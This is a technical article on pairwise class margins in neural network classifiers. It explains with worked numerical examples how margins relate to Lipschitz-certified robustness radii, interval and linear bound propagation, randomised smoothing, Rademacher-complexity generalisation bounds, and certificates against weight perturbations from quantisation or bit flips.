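# Pairwise class margins, neural network robustness and Rademacher complexity

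## Logits, class margins and Rademacher complexity

A neural network classifier scores an input, such as a photograph, for each of K possible classes and predicts the class with the highest score. The pairwise class margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of one other specified class, so it measures the correct class's lead over that class.

Researchers use these gaps to study robustness and generalisation. A prediction is robust if the gap is large compared with how fast the scores can change, because then no small change to the input or to the network's stored weights can alter it. Generalisation is performance on data not used in training, and researchers relate the gaps to it through Rademacher complexity, a number from statistical learning theory for how well a family of functions can fit pure noise. For both purposes, the size of a gap means very little unless one knows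 the scale of the network that produced it.

### Logits and margins

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, write a network with L layers as

$$f_W(x) = W^L\,\rho(W^{L-1}\cdots\rho(W^1x)\cdots).$$

Here x is a list of d numbers, each $W^k$ is a matrix of weights, and ρ is an activation function that acts on each entry separately. A common choice for ρ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. No activation follows the last matrix, so the K outputs can be any real numbers. These raw outputs are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

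$$p_i = \frac{e^{f(x)_i}}{\sum_k e^{f(x)_k}}.$$

Take a network with three classes whose logits on some input are (5, 3, 1), and suppose the first class is correct. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Writing y for the correct class and j for a competitor, the pairwise class margin is

$$m_{yj}(x) = f(x)_y - f(x)_j,$$

which comes to 5 − 3 = 2 against the second class and 5 − 1 = 4 against the third. A margin is also the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities: the first class gets $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the probability of the second. Adding the same number to all three logits changes neither the margins nor the probabilities, which is a good reason to work with gaps rather than with the scores themselves.

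An example has K − 1 pairwise class margins. The least of them is the smallest margin, the gap to the runner-up:

$$M(f(x),y) = f(x)_y - \max_{j\neq y} f(x)_j.$$

If the first class is correct, the logits (5, 3, 1) give margins of 2 and 4, so the smallest margin is 2. If the second class is correct, the margins are −2 and 2, and the smallest is −2. A negative smallest margin means that the network misclassified the example. Accuracy depends only on the smallest margin, but the others matter when the logits change, because the third-highest logit may approach the highest faster than the second-highest does.

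### Why a raw margin has no fixed unit

Now multiply every entry of the last weight matrix by 10. The logits become (50, 30, 10) and the margins 20 and 40. The ranking of the classes stays the same on every possible input, so the new network makes exactly the same decisions as the old one, including the same mistakes, and an adversary has to move an input exactly as far to fool it. Only the softmax probabilities differ: the first class now gets all but about two parts in a billion. (With ReLU and no bias terms, multiplying any other layer by 10 has the same effect, since ReLU lets a positive factor straight through.)

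So a margin of 20 is not evidence of anything on its own. This problem also arises in practice. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) plots the raw margins of AlexNet, an image classifier, after training on true labels and after training on random ones. The two distributions looked similar, although the network can learn something that generalises only from the true labels.

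For robustness, the quantity of interest is the input distance: how far an input must move, in a stated norm, before the predicted class changes. A one-layer classifier with two inputs and two classes is simple enough to work out in full. Let its weights be

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At x = (1, 1) the logits are 3 and 1, so the margin of the first class is 2. Moving the input by (a, b) changes that margin by 7a − 5b. In the most damaging direction, the margin falls by $\sqrt{7^2+5^2}\approx 8.6$ per unit of Euclidean distance, so the two classes tie after a move of 2/8.6, or about 0.23. Multiplying W by 10 raises the margin to 20 and the rate to 86 but leaves the distance at 0.23. Writers on linear classifiers often call the gap in scores the functional margin and the distance the geometric margin. Confusing the two can lead a reader to badly misjudge a result.

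In a deep network the boundary between two classes bends, and no formula this simple gives the distance to it. What one can often get is a cap on the rate. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review of the subject, use the standard condition

$$\|f(u)-f(v)\| \le C\,\|u-v\| \quad\text{for all inputs } u, v.$$

The smallest C that satisfies the Lipschitz condition is the Lipschitz constant of f, the largest factor by which f can magnify a change in its input. Dividing a margin by a suitable Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius, a proven lower bound on the distance from an input to the nearest one that the network classifies differently.

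### Three matrix norms

A single weight matrix is itself a function, and its Lipschitz constant is a norm of the matrix. Which norm it is depends on how one measures the size of a vector. The matrix W above gives a different answer for each of the three measures that the theory of margins uses most:

| Norm of W | Size of a vector | Calculation | Value | Input that attains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
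| Spectral norm | Euclidean length | square root of the largest eigenvalue of $W^\top W$, which is 45 | 6.7 | (1, −1), which W sends to (3, −9) |
| Largest row sum | largest absolute entry | larger of 3 + 0 and 4 + 5 | 9 | (−1, 1), which W sends to (−3, 9) |
| Largest column sum | sum of absolute entries | larger of 3 + 4 and 0 + 5 | 7 | (1, 0), which W sends to (3, −4) |

The sums use absolute values, so the −4 counts as 4. For the spectral norm, $W^\top W$ has diagonal entries of 25 and off-diagonal entries of −20, so its eigenvalues are 45 and 5. Tsai and colleagues write the largest column sum as $\|W\|_{1,\infty}$ and the largest row sum as $\|W^\top\|_{1,\infty}$. Both are convenient for their subject, weight perturbation, where each stored weight may change by up to a small amount ε. Each row's output then changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its inputs.

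All three norms grow tenfold when W does. That is what makes them useful for putting margins on a common scale.

### The ramp loss and margin error

Ordinary training error is the share of training examples with the wrong prediction. An example that the network gets right by a hair counts the same as one it gets right by a mile. The ramp loss gives partial credit instead. For a chosen margin γ > 0 it is

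$$\phi_\gamma(t)=\begin{cases}1 & t\le 0\\ 1-t/\gamma & 0\le t\le\gamma\\ 0 & t\ge\gamma\end{cases}$$

where t is the smallest margin of the example. With γ = 4, the logits (5, 3, 1) have a ramp loss of 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. After the tenfold rescaling the loss is 0, though nothing about the decisions has improved.

The margin error is cruder. It is the share of the n training examples whose smallest margin is below γ:

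$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\{M(f(x_i),y_i)<\gamma\}.$$

Suppose five training examples have smallest margins of −1, 1, 2, 5 and 8, again with γ = 4. Only the first is misclassified, so the training error is 0.2. The ramp losses are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0 and 0, which average 0.45. Three examples have margins below 4, so the margin error is 0.6. The average ramp loss is always at least the training error and at most the margin error. Theorists can therefore work with the ramp loss, which has no jumps, and still get a bound on the classification error.

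### Rademacher complexity

Let ℓ be a loss with values between 0 and 1. The true risk of a classifier f is its expected loss on a fresh example from the same source as the training data, and the empirical risk is its average loss on the training set:

$$R(f)=\mathbb E\,\ell(f(x),y),\qquad R_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

When ℓ counts mistakes, the difference R(f) − R_n(f) is the generalisation gap, the error on new data minus the error on the training data. We cannot compute R(f) directly because it depends on an unknown distribution. The empirical risk R_n(f) is likely to underestimate R(f), because the training algorithm picked f for doing well on the training examples. The size of the underestimate depends on how many other functions the algorithm could have picked.

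The empirical Rademacher complexity puts a number on that freedom. For a class G of functions and a sample $S=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$, it is

$$\mathcal R_S(G)=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{g\in G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(z_i)\right],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is +1 or −1 on an independent fair coin flip. In words: flip a coin for every example, find the function in the class whose values agree best with the flips, note how good the agreement is, and average over all possible flips. (The symbol "sup" means the maximum, or the limit of the best achievable values where no function attains one.)

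A simple example of Rademacher complexity has two points and a class with one function, whose value is 1 at both. The four equally likely sign patterns (+,+), (+,−), (−,+) and (−,−) give agreements of 1, 0, 0 and −1, which average to 0. The average is 0 for any single function, whatever its values, because the same function is used for every sign pattern.

If the class also contains the opposite function, with the value −1 at both points, that function is the better match for (−,−) and scores 1. The four results become 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the complexity, which is their average, is 1/2. If the class holds all four possible patterns of plus and minus, some function matches every outcome and the complexity reaches 1. Telgarsky's *Deep learning theory lecture notes* use the same cases as sanity checks, but without the division by n, so two opposite functions on two points score 1 there instead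 of 1/2. With more data, the complexity of two opposite functions shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, to about 0.08 on 100 points.

### The standard bound

Write $\ell_F$ for the class of losses that arises when f ranges over a class F of classifiers. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, every f in F satisfies

$$R(f)\;\le\;R_n(f)+2\,\mathcal R_S(\ell_F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

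One can compute the empirical risk from the training set. The complexity term accounts for having searched a whole class of functions, and it is zero if the class has only one member. The last term covers the chance that the sample was unrepresentative. It shrinks with more data and grows very slowly as the required confidence increases. With δ = 0.05, it is about 0.13 for 1,000 examples and 0.013 for 100,000.

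Mohri's lecture slides *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, which credit the bound to Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), derive the constants from the largest gap between true and empirical risk over all functions in the class. Replacing one training example changes this gap by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to quantities that no single data point can change much, then shows that the gap exceeds its average by at most $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, except with probability at most δ/2.

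To bound the average, Mohri compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. Swapping an example with its counterpart in the other sample makes no difference on average, and each swap reverses a sign, so the signs can be set by coin flips. Each sample contributes one Rademacher complexity, which gives the factor of 2. The resulting bound uses the complexity averaged over all possible samples, and a second use of McDiarmid's inequality replaces this with the complexity on the actual training sample. This step adds the same square root twice, because the complexity is multiplied by 2, bringing the total to three square roots. Each use of the inequality is allowed to fail with probability δ/2, which is why the formula has ln(2/δ). Bartlett and colleagues have ln(1/δ) instead, but the difference is small at ordinary sample sizes.

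The bound holds for every f in F at once, including the one the training algorithm chooses, but this generality can make it useless. Suppose there are two classes and F is rich enough to produce every pattern of labels on the sample. The complexity of the predictions, written as +1 and −1, is then 1. Mohri shows that measuring mistakes instead of predictions halves this figure, and the bound doubles it again, so the complexity term alone is 1. The bound is then vacuous, because an error rate can never exceed 1. Bartlett and colleagues point out that neural networks in standard configurations can fit random labels, so any analysis that only counts possible labellings has the same problem.

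Margins offer a way out, because the ramp loss depends on the size of the scores as well as on which is largest. Its slope is never steeper than 1/γ. A general lemma, which Telgarsky proves in the *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, states that passing a class of functions through a function of slope at most 1/γ multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most 1/γ. Write $M_F$ for the class of smallest-margin functions that F produces. The error rate on new data is then at most

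$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma\big(M(f(x_i),y_i)\big)+\frac2\gamma\,\mathcal R_S(M_F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A larger γ shrinks the complexity term but raises the average ramp loss, since more examples have margins below γ. The survey *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that even after a network classifies all its training data correctly, moving to a more complex class might still improve the bound if the margins grow enough to offset the added complexity.

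Rescaling the networks does not improve the bound. Multiplying the last layer of every network in F by 10 multiplies both the margins and $\mathcal R_S(M_F)$ by 10, so if γ is also multiplied by 10, the bound is unchanged. Margins help only to the extent that they are large relative to how well the class of networks can fit random noise. Applying the bound to deep networks requires an upper limit on $\mathcal R_S(M_F)$, which is usually derived from the norms of the weight matrices.

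### Origins of margin theory

Margins became prominent in machine learning through support vector machines, which choose the separating boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples, and through boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Each round of boosting adds another classifier, but margin bounds stay flat or even fall. For neural networks, older theory suggested that the number of training examples should grow at least in line with the number of adjustable weights. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, showed that the size of the weights can matter more than their number if a network with small weights also has a small squared error on its training data. The conference version, Bartlett (1996), measured size by the sum of the absolute weights attached to each unit, which is close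 to the row sum above. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, developed Rademacher complexity into a general tool for bounding risk. In 2021, Tsai and colleagues bounded how far weight perturbation can shift a pairwise class margin, built that worst-case shift into the ramp loss, and bounded the Rademacher complexity of the result. They describe this as the first "integral study" of robustness in pairwise margins and generalisation under weight perturbation. The claim is narrower than it may sound, since earlier work had already covered random noise in the weights and worst-case changes to the input.

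## Proofs about one network: what margins certify when the input changes

As an input changes, its pairwise class margins can shrink at different rates, so careful certification compares each margin with its own rate.

### The certificate

Suppose a network correctly assigns x to class y. Pick a competitor j, and let $L_{yj}$ be the Lipschitz constant of the gap $m_{yj}$, treated as a function of the input. If an adversary adds a perturbation δ, the Lipschitz condition gives

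$$|m_{yj}(x+\delta)-m_{yj}(x)|\le L_{yj}\|\delta\|.$$

Only a fall in the gap can hurt, so the useful half of this is

$$m_{yj}(x+\delta)\ge m_{yj}(x)-L_{yj}\|\delta\|.$$

The right-hand side stays positive as long as δ is smaller than $m_{yj}(x)/L_{yj}$. The prediction survives if this holds against every competitor at once, so the certified radius is the least of the ratios:

$$r(x)=\min_{j\ne y}\frac{m_{yj}(x)}{L_{yj}}.$$

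Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) derive the certificate in this form in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*. Any upper bound on $L_{yj}$ can replace the exact constant, although a loose bound makes the radius smaller than necessary. An underestimate can make the certificate false.

A class ranked below the runner-up can set the certified radius. Suppose the second-placed class trails the top class by 2 and that gap has a Lipschitz constant of 1, while the third-placed class trails by 3 with a constant of 3. The ratios of gap to constant are 2 and 1, so the third-placed class sets the certified radius at 1. Using only the runner-up would give a radius of 2, twice what the constants justify.

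### One constant for all pairs

A classifier with 1,000 classes has 499,500 pairs of classes, so it is often easier to use a single Lipschitz constant L for the whole vector of logits, with changes in both the input and the logits measured by Euclidean length.

Let u be the change in the logits when the input moves by δ. Its length is at most L‖δ‖. The gap between y and j changes by $u_y-u_j$, and for a given length of u the worst case is that the correct logit falls and the competitor rises by equal amounts. Each then moves by $\|u\|/\sqrt2$, because the two squares must add up to $\|u\|^2$. The gap loses twice that, or $\sqrt2\,\|u\|$. Since this rate is the same for every competitor, the smallest margin now does decide the matter:

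$$r(x)=\frac{M(f(x),y)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this rule.

The factor √2 is specific to Euclidean length. Luo and colleagues prove that for the general p-norm the factor is $2^{1-1/p}$. It is 1 if we measure changes by the sum of absolute entries, because that sum limits the combined change in the two logits. It rises to 2 for the largest absolute entry, because both logits can then change by the full amount at once. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021) use the factor of 2 in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*. Their neurons compute distances instead of weighted sums, which gives the whole network a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the ℓ∞ norm. Half the smallest margin is therefore a certified radius.

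### Using the last layer

Most classifiers end with a linear layer. If h(x) is the input to that layer and $w_y$ and $w_j$ are the rows of its matrix for the two classes, then (leaving out bias terms, which do not affect the rate) the gap is $(w_y-w_j)\cdot h(x)$. With $L_h$ for the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer,

$$L_{yj}\le\|w_y-w_j\|\,L_h.$$

Tsuzuku and colleagues used this version in their experiments, which included the largest network certified up to then, to their knowledge. It can be far tighter than the √2 rule because the part that two rows share changes both logits equally and doesn't affect the gap between them. For example, the rows (10, 1) and (10, −1) differ by (0, 2), which has length 2, so the gap can fall at a rate of at most 2. The spectral norm of the matrix is about 14.1, so the √2 rule allows a rate of 20, which is ten times too high.

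An intermediate option is to give each logit its own Lipschitz constant $K_i$ and add the constants of the two classes. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build this sum into the network as an extra output. They raise each competitor's logit by $(K_i+K_y)\varepsilon$, where y is the predicted class, and the network abstains if any raised competitor wins. Whenever it does not abstain, its prediction holds for every input within ε. (They also give a tighter version with pairwise constants.)

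The one-layer classifier from the previous section, with rows (3, 0) and (−4, 5) and a margin of 2 at the input (1, 1), shows how the three rules compare:

| Rule | Fastest fall of the gap per unit of distance | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| √2 times the spectral norm | 9.49 | 0.211 |
| Sum of the two logits' constants, 3 + 6.40 | 9.40 | 0.213 |
| Length of the row difference (7, −5) | 8.60 | 0.232 |

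The last figure is the true input distance. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) pointed out in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that the pairwise certificate is exact for a linear classifier.

### Local and global constants

Hein and Andriushchenko were the first to prove guarantees of this kind for individual inputs. They used local constants. Write $L_{yj}(x,R)$ for the fastest rate at which the gap can change within distance R of x. Their certified radius is

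$$r(x)=\max_{R>0}\,\min\left\{R,\ \min_{j\ne y}\frac{m_{yj}(x)}{L_{yj}(x,R)}\right\}.$$

The extra R is needed because a local constant that holds within distance R does not bound the slope further out. With a margin of 2 and a local constant of 1 within distance 1, the ratio is 2, but the certificate extends only to distance 1. If the constant within distance 1.5 is 1.25, the ratio falls to 1.6 and the certificate grows to 1.5. The best R balances a larger region against a smaller ratio.

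They argue for local constants on the grounds that an ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat over large regions, with steep transitions between them. A global constant reflects only the steep parts, even for inputs far from any of them. In their experiments the local constants were up to 8 times smaller than global ones. However, they worked out the bound for networks with one hidden layer and warned that the computation grows rapidly with more layers.

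A global constant, by contrast, needs computing only once, after which each certificate takes about as much computation as a prediction. Leino and colleagues also proved that global constants can, in principle, certify as much as local ones. If local constants certify a finite set of points at radius ε, then some other classifier gives the same predictions on those points and certifies them all with its global constant. Two certified points with different labels must be more than 2ε apart, or some input would lie within ε of both and need two labels. The new classifier can therefore put its boundary halfway between differently labelled points and let its score grow in proportion to the distance from the boundary, so that the slope is the same everywhere. I would not rely too heavily on this theorem, though.

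It guarantees only that such a classifier exists. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find it and that the computable bound on its constant may be too loose to use.

### Comparing two networks

Suppose network A has a smallest margin of 10 at some input and a Lipschitz constant of 50, while network B has a margin of 1 and a constant of 1. The √2 rule certifies a radius of 10/(√2 · 50) ≈ 0.14 for A and 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for B. B's certified radius is five times as large as A's, even though its margin is a tenth of A's.

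This does not yet prove that B is more robust. A's radius is only a lower bound, so its nearest misclassified input could be much further away. To show that A is less robust, an attack must find an input closer than 0.71 that A misclassifies.

In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) give an example with both kinds of evidence, using a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. ResNet-56, an ordinary 56-layer network, had a margin of 10.2 on the photograph, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, so its input distance was more than three times that of ResNet-56. This is a single image that they chose as an illustration.

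A fair comparison of certificates has to use the same norm. In one experiment on images of 784 pixels, Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median Euclidean radius of 1.02. Changing every pixel by 0.036 already uses up that distance, so the same certificate covers changes of only 0.036 per pixel. An earlier method by Kolter and Wong certified changes of up to 0.1 per pixel for more than 94% of images, which looks better. But a guarantee of 0.1 per pixel implies a Euclidean radius of only 0.1. Each method wins in its own norm. (The pixel scale matters too: a change of 1 on a scale from 0 to 255 is a change of 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.)

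The average certified radius can also mislead. Suppose two networks classify the same five test images correctly. One has certified radii of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 2 and 2, and the other has a radius of 0.5 on every image. The first has the higher mean, 0.86 against 0.5, but at a radius of 0.3 its certified accuracy is 40% and the second's is 100%. At a radius of 1, the first still has 40% and the second has 0%. A comparison at a single radius should therefore use the same radius for both networks, and the whole distribution of radii is more informative than any one figure.

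The Lipschitz constant must be a proven upper bound as well. CLEVER, a method that Luo and colleagues describe, estimates local constants by sampling gradients. These estimates are tighter than proven bounds, but they can't certify a radius. The power method, the usual way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early makes the constant too small and the radius too large. The theorem behind Leino's method is correct, but Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the method's reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance.

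### Bounding the margins over a region

One can certify a prediction at x without a Lipschitz constant by computing a lower bound on each pairwise class margin over a whole region around x, for example all inputs whose entries differ from those of x by at most ε. If all the bounds are positive, the prediction is the same for every input in the region.

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation, which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, developed for training large networks. It tracks an interval for every neuron. If the inputs to a linear layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, the outputs have

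$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so one simply applies it to both ends of each interval. The whole calculation costs about as much as two ordinary predictions.

Take a network with two hidden neurons,

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$

and logits $f_y=2h_1+h_2$ and $f_j=2h_1-h_2$. At x = (2, 1) the neurons have values 3 and 1, the logits are 7 and 5, and the margin is 2. Now let each input entry vary by up to 0.25. Then $h_1$ lies between 2.5 and 3.5, and $h_2$ between 0.5 and 1.5.

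If we bound each logit separately, $f_y$ is at least 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 and $f_j$ is at most 7 − 0.5 = 6.5. The lower bound on the margin is then −1, so the certificate fails. But the difference of the two logits is $2h_2$, which is never below 1, so the prediction is safe. The separate bounds failed because they combined $h_1=2.5$ in one logit with $h_1=3.5$ in the other, and no single input produces both values.

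Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the subtraction with the last linear layer before computing any bounds. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) does the same, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) likewise defines the method's goal as lower bounds on the differences between logits.

The same problem can still arise in earlier layers. Suppose a third class k has logit $f_k=h_1+2h_2+1.2$, which is 6.2 at x. The margin over k is $h_1-h_2-1.2$, or 0.8. Intervals give a lower bound of 2.5 − 1.5 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the certificate fails again. But both neurons stay positive throughout the region, so $h_1-h_2$ equals $2x_2$, which is at least 1.5, and the true margin is at least 0.3. The interval bound is lower because it bounds each neuron separately, ignoring that both depend on the same $x_1$, whose effects cancel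 in $h_1-h_2$.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) traces the loss of precision to when absolute values are taken. The layer-by-layer calculation multiplies the absolute values of the matrices, whereas the exact calculation for a linear network multiplies the matrices first, so opposite signs can cancel. The paper also proves that exact interval bounds on the logit differences would fully determine robustness. The imprecision comes from passing boxes through one layer after another, not from using a box at the end.

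Linear relaxations keep more of this information. Suppose the input t to a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. With $s=u/(u-l)$,

$$s\,t\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(t)\ \le\ s\,(t-l).$$

If a ReLU's input t ranges from −1 to 3, its output lies between 0.75t and 0.75t + 0.75. Replacing each undecided ReLU with such a pair of lines gives upper and lower bounds on the logits that are linear functions of the original input, so the shared $x_1$ cancels. *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization* (2019) describes this construction in detail. In the example above, no ReLU is undecided, and the linear bounds recover the exact minimum of 0.3. However, according to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), relaxations based on linear bounds take as much computation as a number of network evaluations proportional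 to the number of input entries.

Interval and linear relaxation methods either certify the prediction for one chosen ε or return "unknown", so finding a radius requires repeating the calculation for different values of ε. A Lipschitz certificate gives the radius directly. Leino and colleagues timed several methods on the full CIFAR-10 test set. Their method took 0.4 seconds, while a relaxation method by Wong and colleagues took 2,515.6 seconds on a different graphics card. However, they found that multiplying layer constants gives loose results when the input change is measured by its largest absolute entry, which is the most natural norm for intervals.

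The slowest method in that comparison, at 36,845.5 seconds, was randomised smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote among the network's predictions. Brau and colleagues show that this too is a margin certificate. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the vote shares of the top two classes, and let $\Psi^{-1}$ convert a probability to the matching point on the standard normal curve. The gap $\Psi^{-1}(p_A)-\Psi^{-1}(p_B)$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/σ whatever the underlying network is, so the certified radius is

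$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Psi^{-1}(p_A)-\Psi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, this comes to about 0.64. The certificate applies to the voting classifier, not the original network. It holds only with high probability because sampling gives estimates of the shares, not their exact values.

### Limits of input certificates

All of these methods compute lower bounds because the exact answer is hard to compute. Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Each ReLU is either on or off, and once every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear and easy to analyse. But 50 units whose states are not fixed allow 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. Unless P = NP, every exact method must take more than polynomial time on some networks. Exact verification can still work on networks of modest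 size. Reluplex proved several properties of networks with 300 ReLU units each, intended for use on board aircraft. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per test image. If neither it nor a simpler fallback reached an answer, they counted the image as vulnerable, so their reported error rates may be too high.

Bounding a network's Lipschitz constant takes little compute, mainly because one can multiply the spectral norms of its layers, but this product can be far larger than the true constant. Consider two layers with a ReLU between them. The first multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second does the reverse. Each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the product is 100, but the network's true constant is 1 because each layer shrinks the coordinate that the other stretches.

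Fazlyab and colleagues get a better bound by writing ReLU(t) as t/2 + |t|/2. The first half is linear, so one can multiply the matrices before taking the norm:

$$L\le\tfrac12\|W^2W^1\|+\tfrac12\|W^2\|\,\|W^1\|.$$

In the example this gives 0.5 + 50 = 50.5, which is about half the product but still far above 1. They prove that their bound is never worse than the product and report that it is much better for deep networks.

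Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much the product costs in practice. On an ordinarily trained network, the median certified radius was 0.012, while DeepFool, a program that searches for nearby misclassified inputs, needed a median change of 0.97. The true distances lie somewhere in between. They estimated that the product of layer constants was 39.9 times the network's global Lipschitz constant, whereas using a global constant instead of a local one cost only a factor of 1.13. The remaining factor, between the local certificate and the attack, was 1.82. So for that network, nearly all of the looseness came from multiplying layers. Training for large certified radii, a subject for a later section, cut the factor of 39.9 to 1.42. (The global and local constants here are estimates from the steepest gradients that a search turned up, so the breakdown is approximate.)

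Some networks have no finite Lipschitz constant. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, rely on self-attention, in which each position in a sequence takes a weighted average over all positions, with weights that depend on products of the inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that the standard dot-product form is not Lipschitz in any p-norm. For example, let three positions hold the numbers 0, 10 and −10, and let the weights be the softmax of the plain products. The first position starts with equal weights on all three. Moving its value slightly away from 0 shifts the weights towards 10 or −10, and its output changes by about 67 times as much as its value. With 100 and −100 in place of 10 and −10, the factor is about 6,667, and it grows without limit as the numbers get larger.

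Within a bounded region the rate is finite, but *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that the known bounds grow with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence. Replacing the products with squared distances gives a finite constant for any fixed length, though according to Luo and colleagues the resulting Euclidean bound grows at about √n log n for n positions. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Text poses a further difficulty because words do not vary continuously. For convolutional text classifiers, Rocamora and colleagues measured distance in character edits, so the certified radius is a number of edits.

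A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. If a network is confidently wrong about an image, the same calculation, with the predicted class in place of the correct one, proves that it stays wrong throughout a ball around that image. A classifier that gives every input the same label has an infinite radius everywhere. Certified accuracy therefore counts only certified examples that the network classifies correctly, so measuring it requires a labelled test set. The radius can still be computed for a new input with no label, but it doesn't show whether the prediction is correct.

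## Proofs about one network: what margins certify when the weights change

A certificate for the input assumes that the weights are fixed, but weights often change after training, most commonly through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory and energy. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard grid for this. With d bits, the allowed values are multiples of a step q, from $-2^{d-2}q$ to $2^{d-2}q$. If all weights lie between −1 and 1, 8 bits give a step of 1/64, and rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, or about 0.008. With 4 bits the limit is 0.125.

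Faulty memory can also change weights. Running a chip at low voltage saves energy but flips some stored bits, and attackers can flip bits on purpose. Weng and colleagues cite work in which slight changes to a single layer made a network misclassify chosen images but classify others as before. Analog chips also add noise to the weights, and *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) tests noise-resistant training on simulations of such hardware.

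Most of the proofs let each weight change by at most ε. This suits rounding but not bit flips. In the usual code for signed integers, flipping the lowest bit of an 8-bit weight changes the weight by one step on the grid above, about 0.016, but flipping the highest bit changes it by 128 steps, or 2. Gaussian noise has no limit, so a certificate that assumes a limit can hold only with high probability.

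Any change to the weights within the limit leaves every certified prediction the same, so the network's accuracy after the change is at least its certified accuracy.

### Changing one layer

Theorem 1 of Tsai and colleagues limits how much a pairwise class margin can change when only layer N of the L-layer network from the first section changes, where N is before the last layer. The proof follows the error forwards through the network.

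Let $z^{N-1}$ be the activations entering layer N, or the input if N = 1. Each neuron's weighted sum in layer N changes by at most $\varepsilon\|z^{N-1}\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The activation function cannot enlarge this change, because the theorem assumes its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. In the next layer, each neuron's weighted sum changes by at most the largest change in layer N's activations times the sum of the absolute weights in that neuron's row. Each layer k between N and the last therefore multiplies the bound by its largest such row sum, $R_k$.

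At the last layer, let $w_y$ and $w_j$ be the rows for the two classes. The margin moves by the dot product of $w_y-w_j$ with the change in the activations, which is at most $\|w_y-w_j\|_1$ times the largest entry of that change. With $\hat m_{yj}$ for the margin of the altered network,

$$|\hat m_{yj}(x)-m_{yj}(x)|\le\varepsilon\,\|w_y-w_j\|_1\,\|z^{N-1}\|_1\prod_{k=N+1}^{L-1}R_k.$$

Suppose ε is 0.01, the two rows have an L1 difference of 4, the activations entering the layer sum to 2, and the one layer in between has a largest row sum of 3. The margin then moves by at most 0.01 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 0.24. A margin of 0.5 survives, because it can't fall below 0.26. A margin of 0.2 has no such guarantee: the bound allows it to fall to −0.04, although it may well survive. (With the 8-bit rounding above, each weight moves by at most 1/128 and the margin by at most 24/128, or about 0.19, so even 0.2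 is safe.)

As with changes to the input, a certificate has to cover every competitor, not only the runner-up.

The bound is exact for some networks. Let the input be the single number 2, the first layer have two neurons, both rows of the second layer be (1.5, 1.5), and $w_y-w_j$ be (2, 2). If all the ReLUs are on, lowering both first-layer weights by 0.01 lowers the first-layer activations by 0.02 each, the second-layer activations by 0.06 each, and the margin by 0.24.

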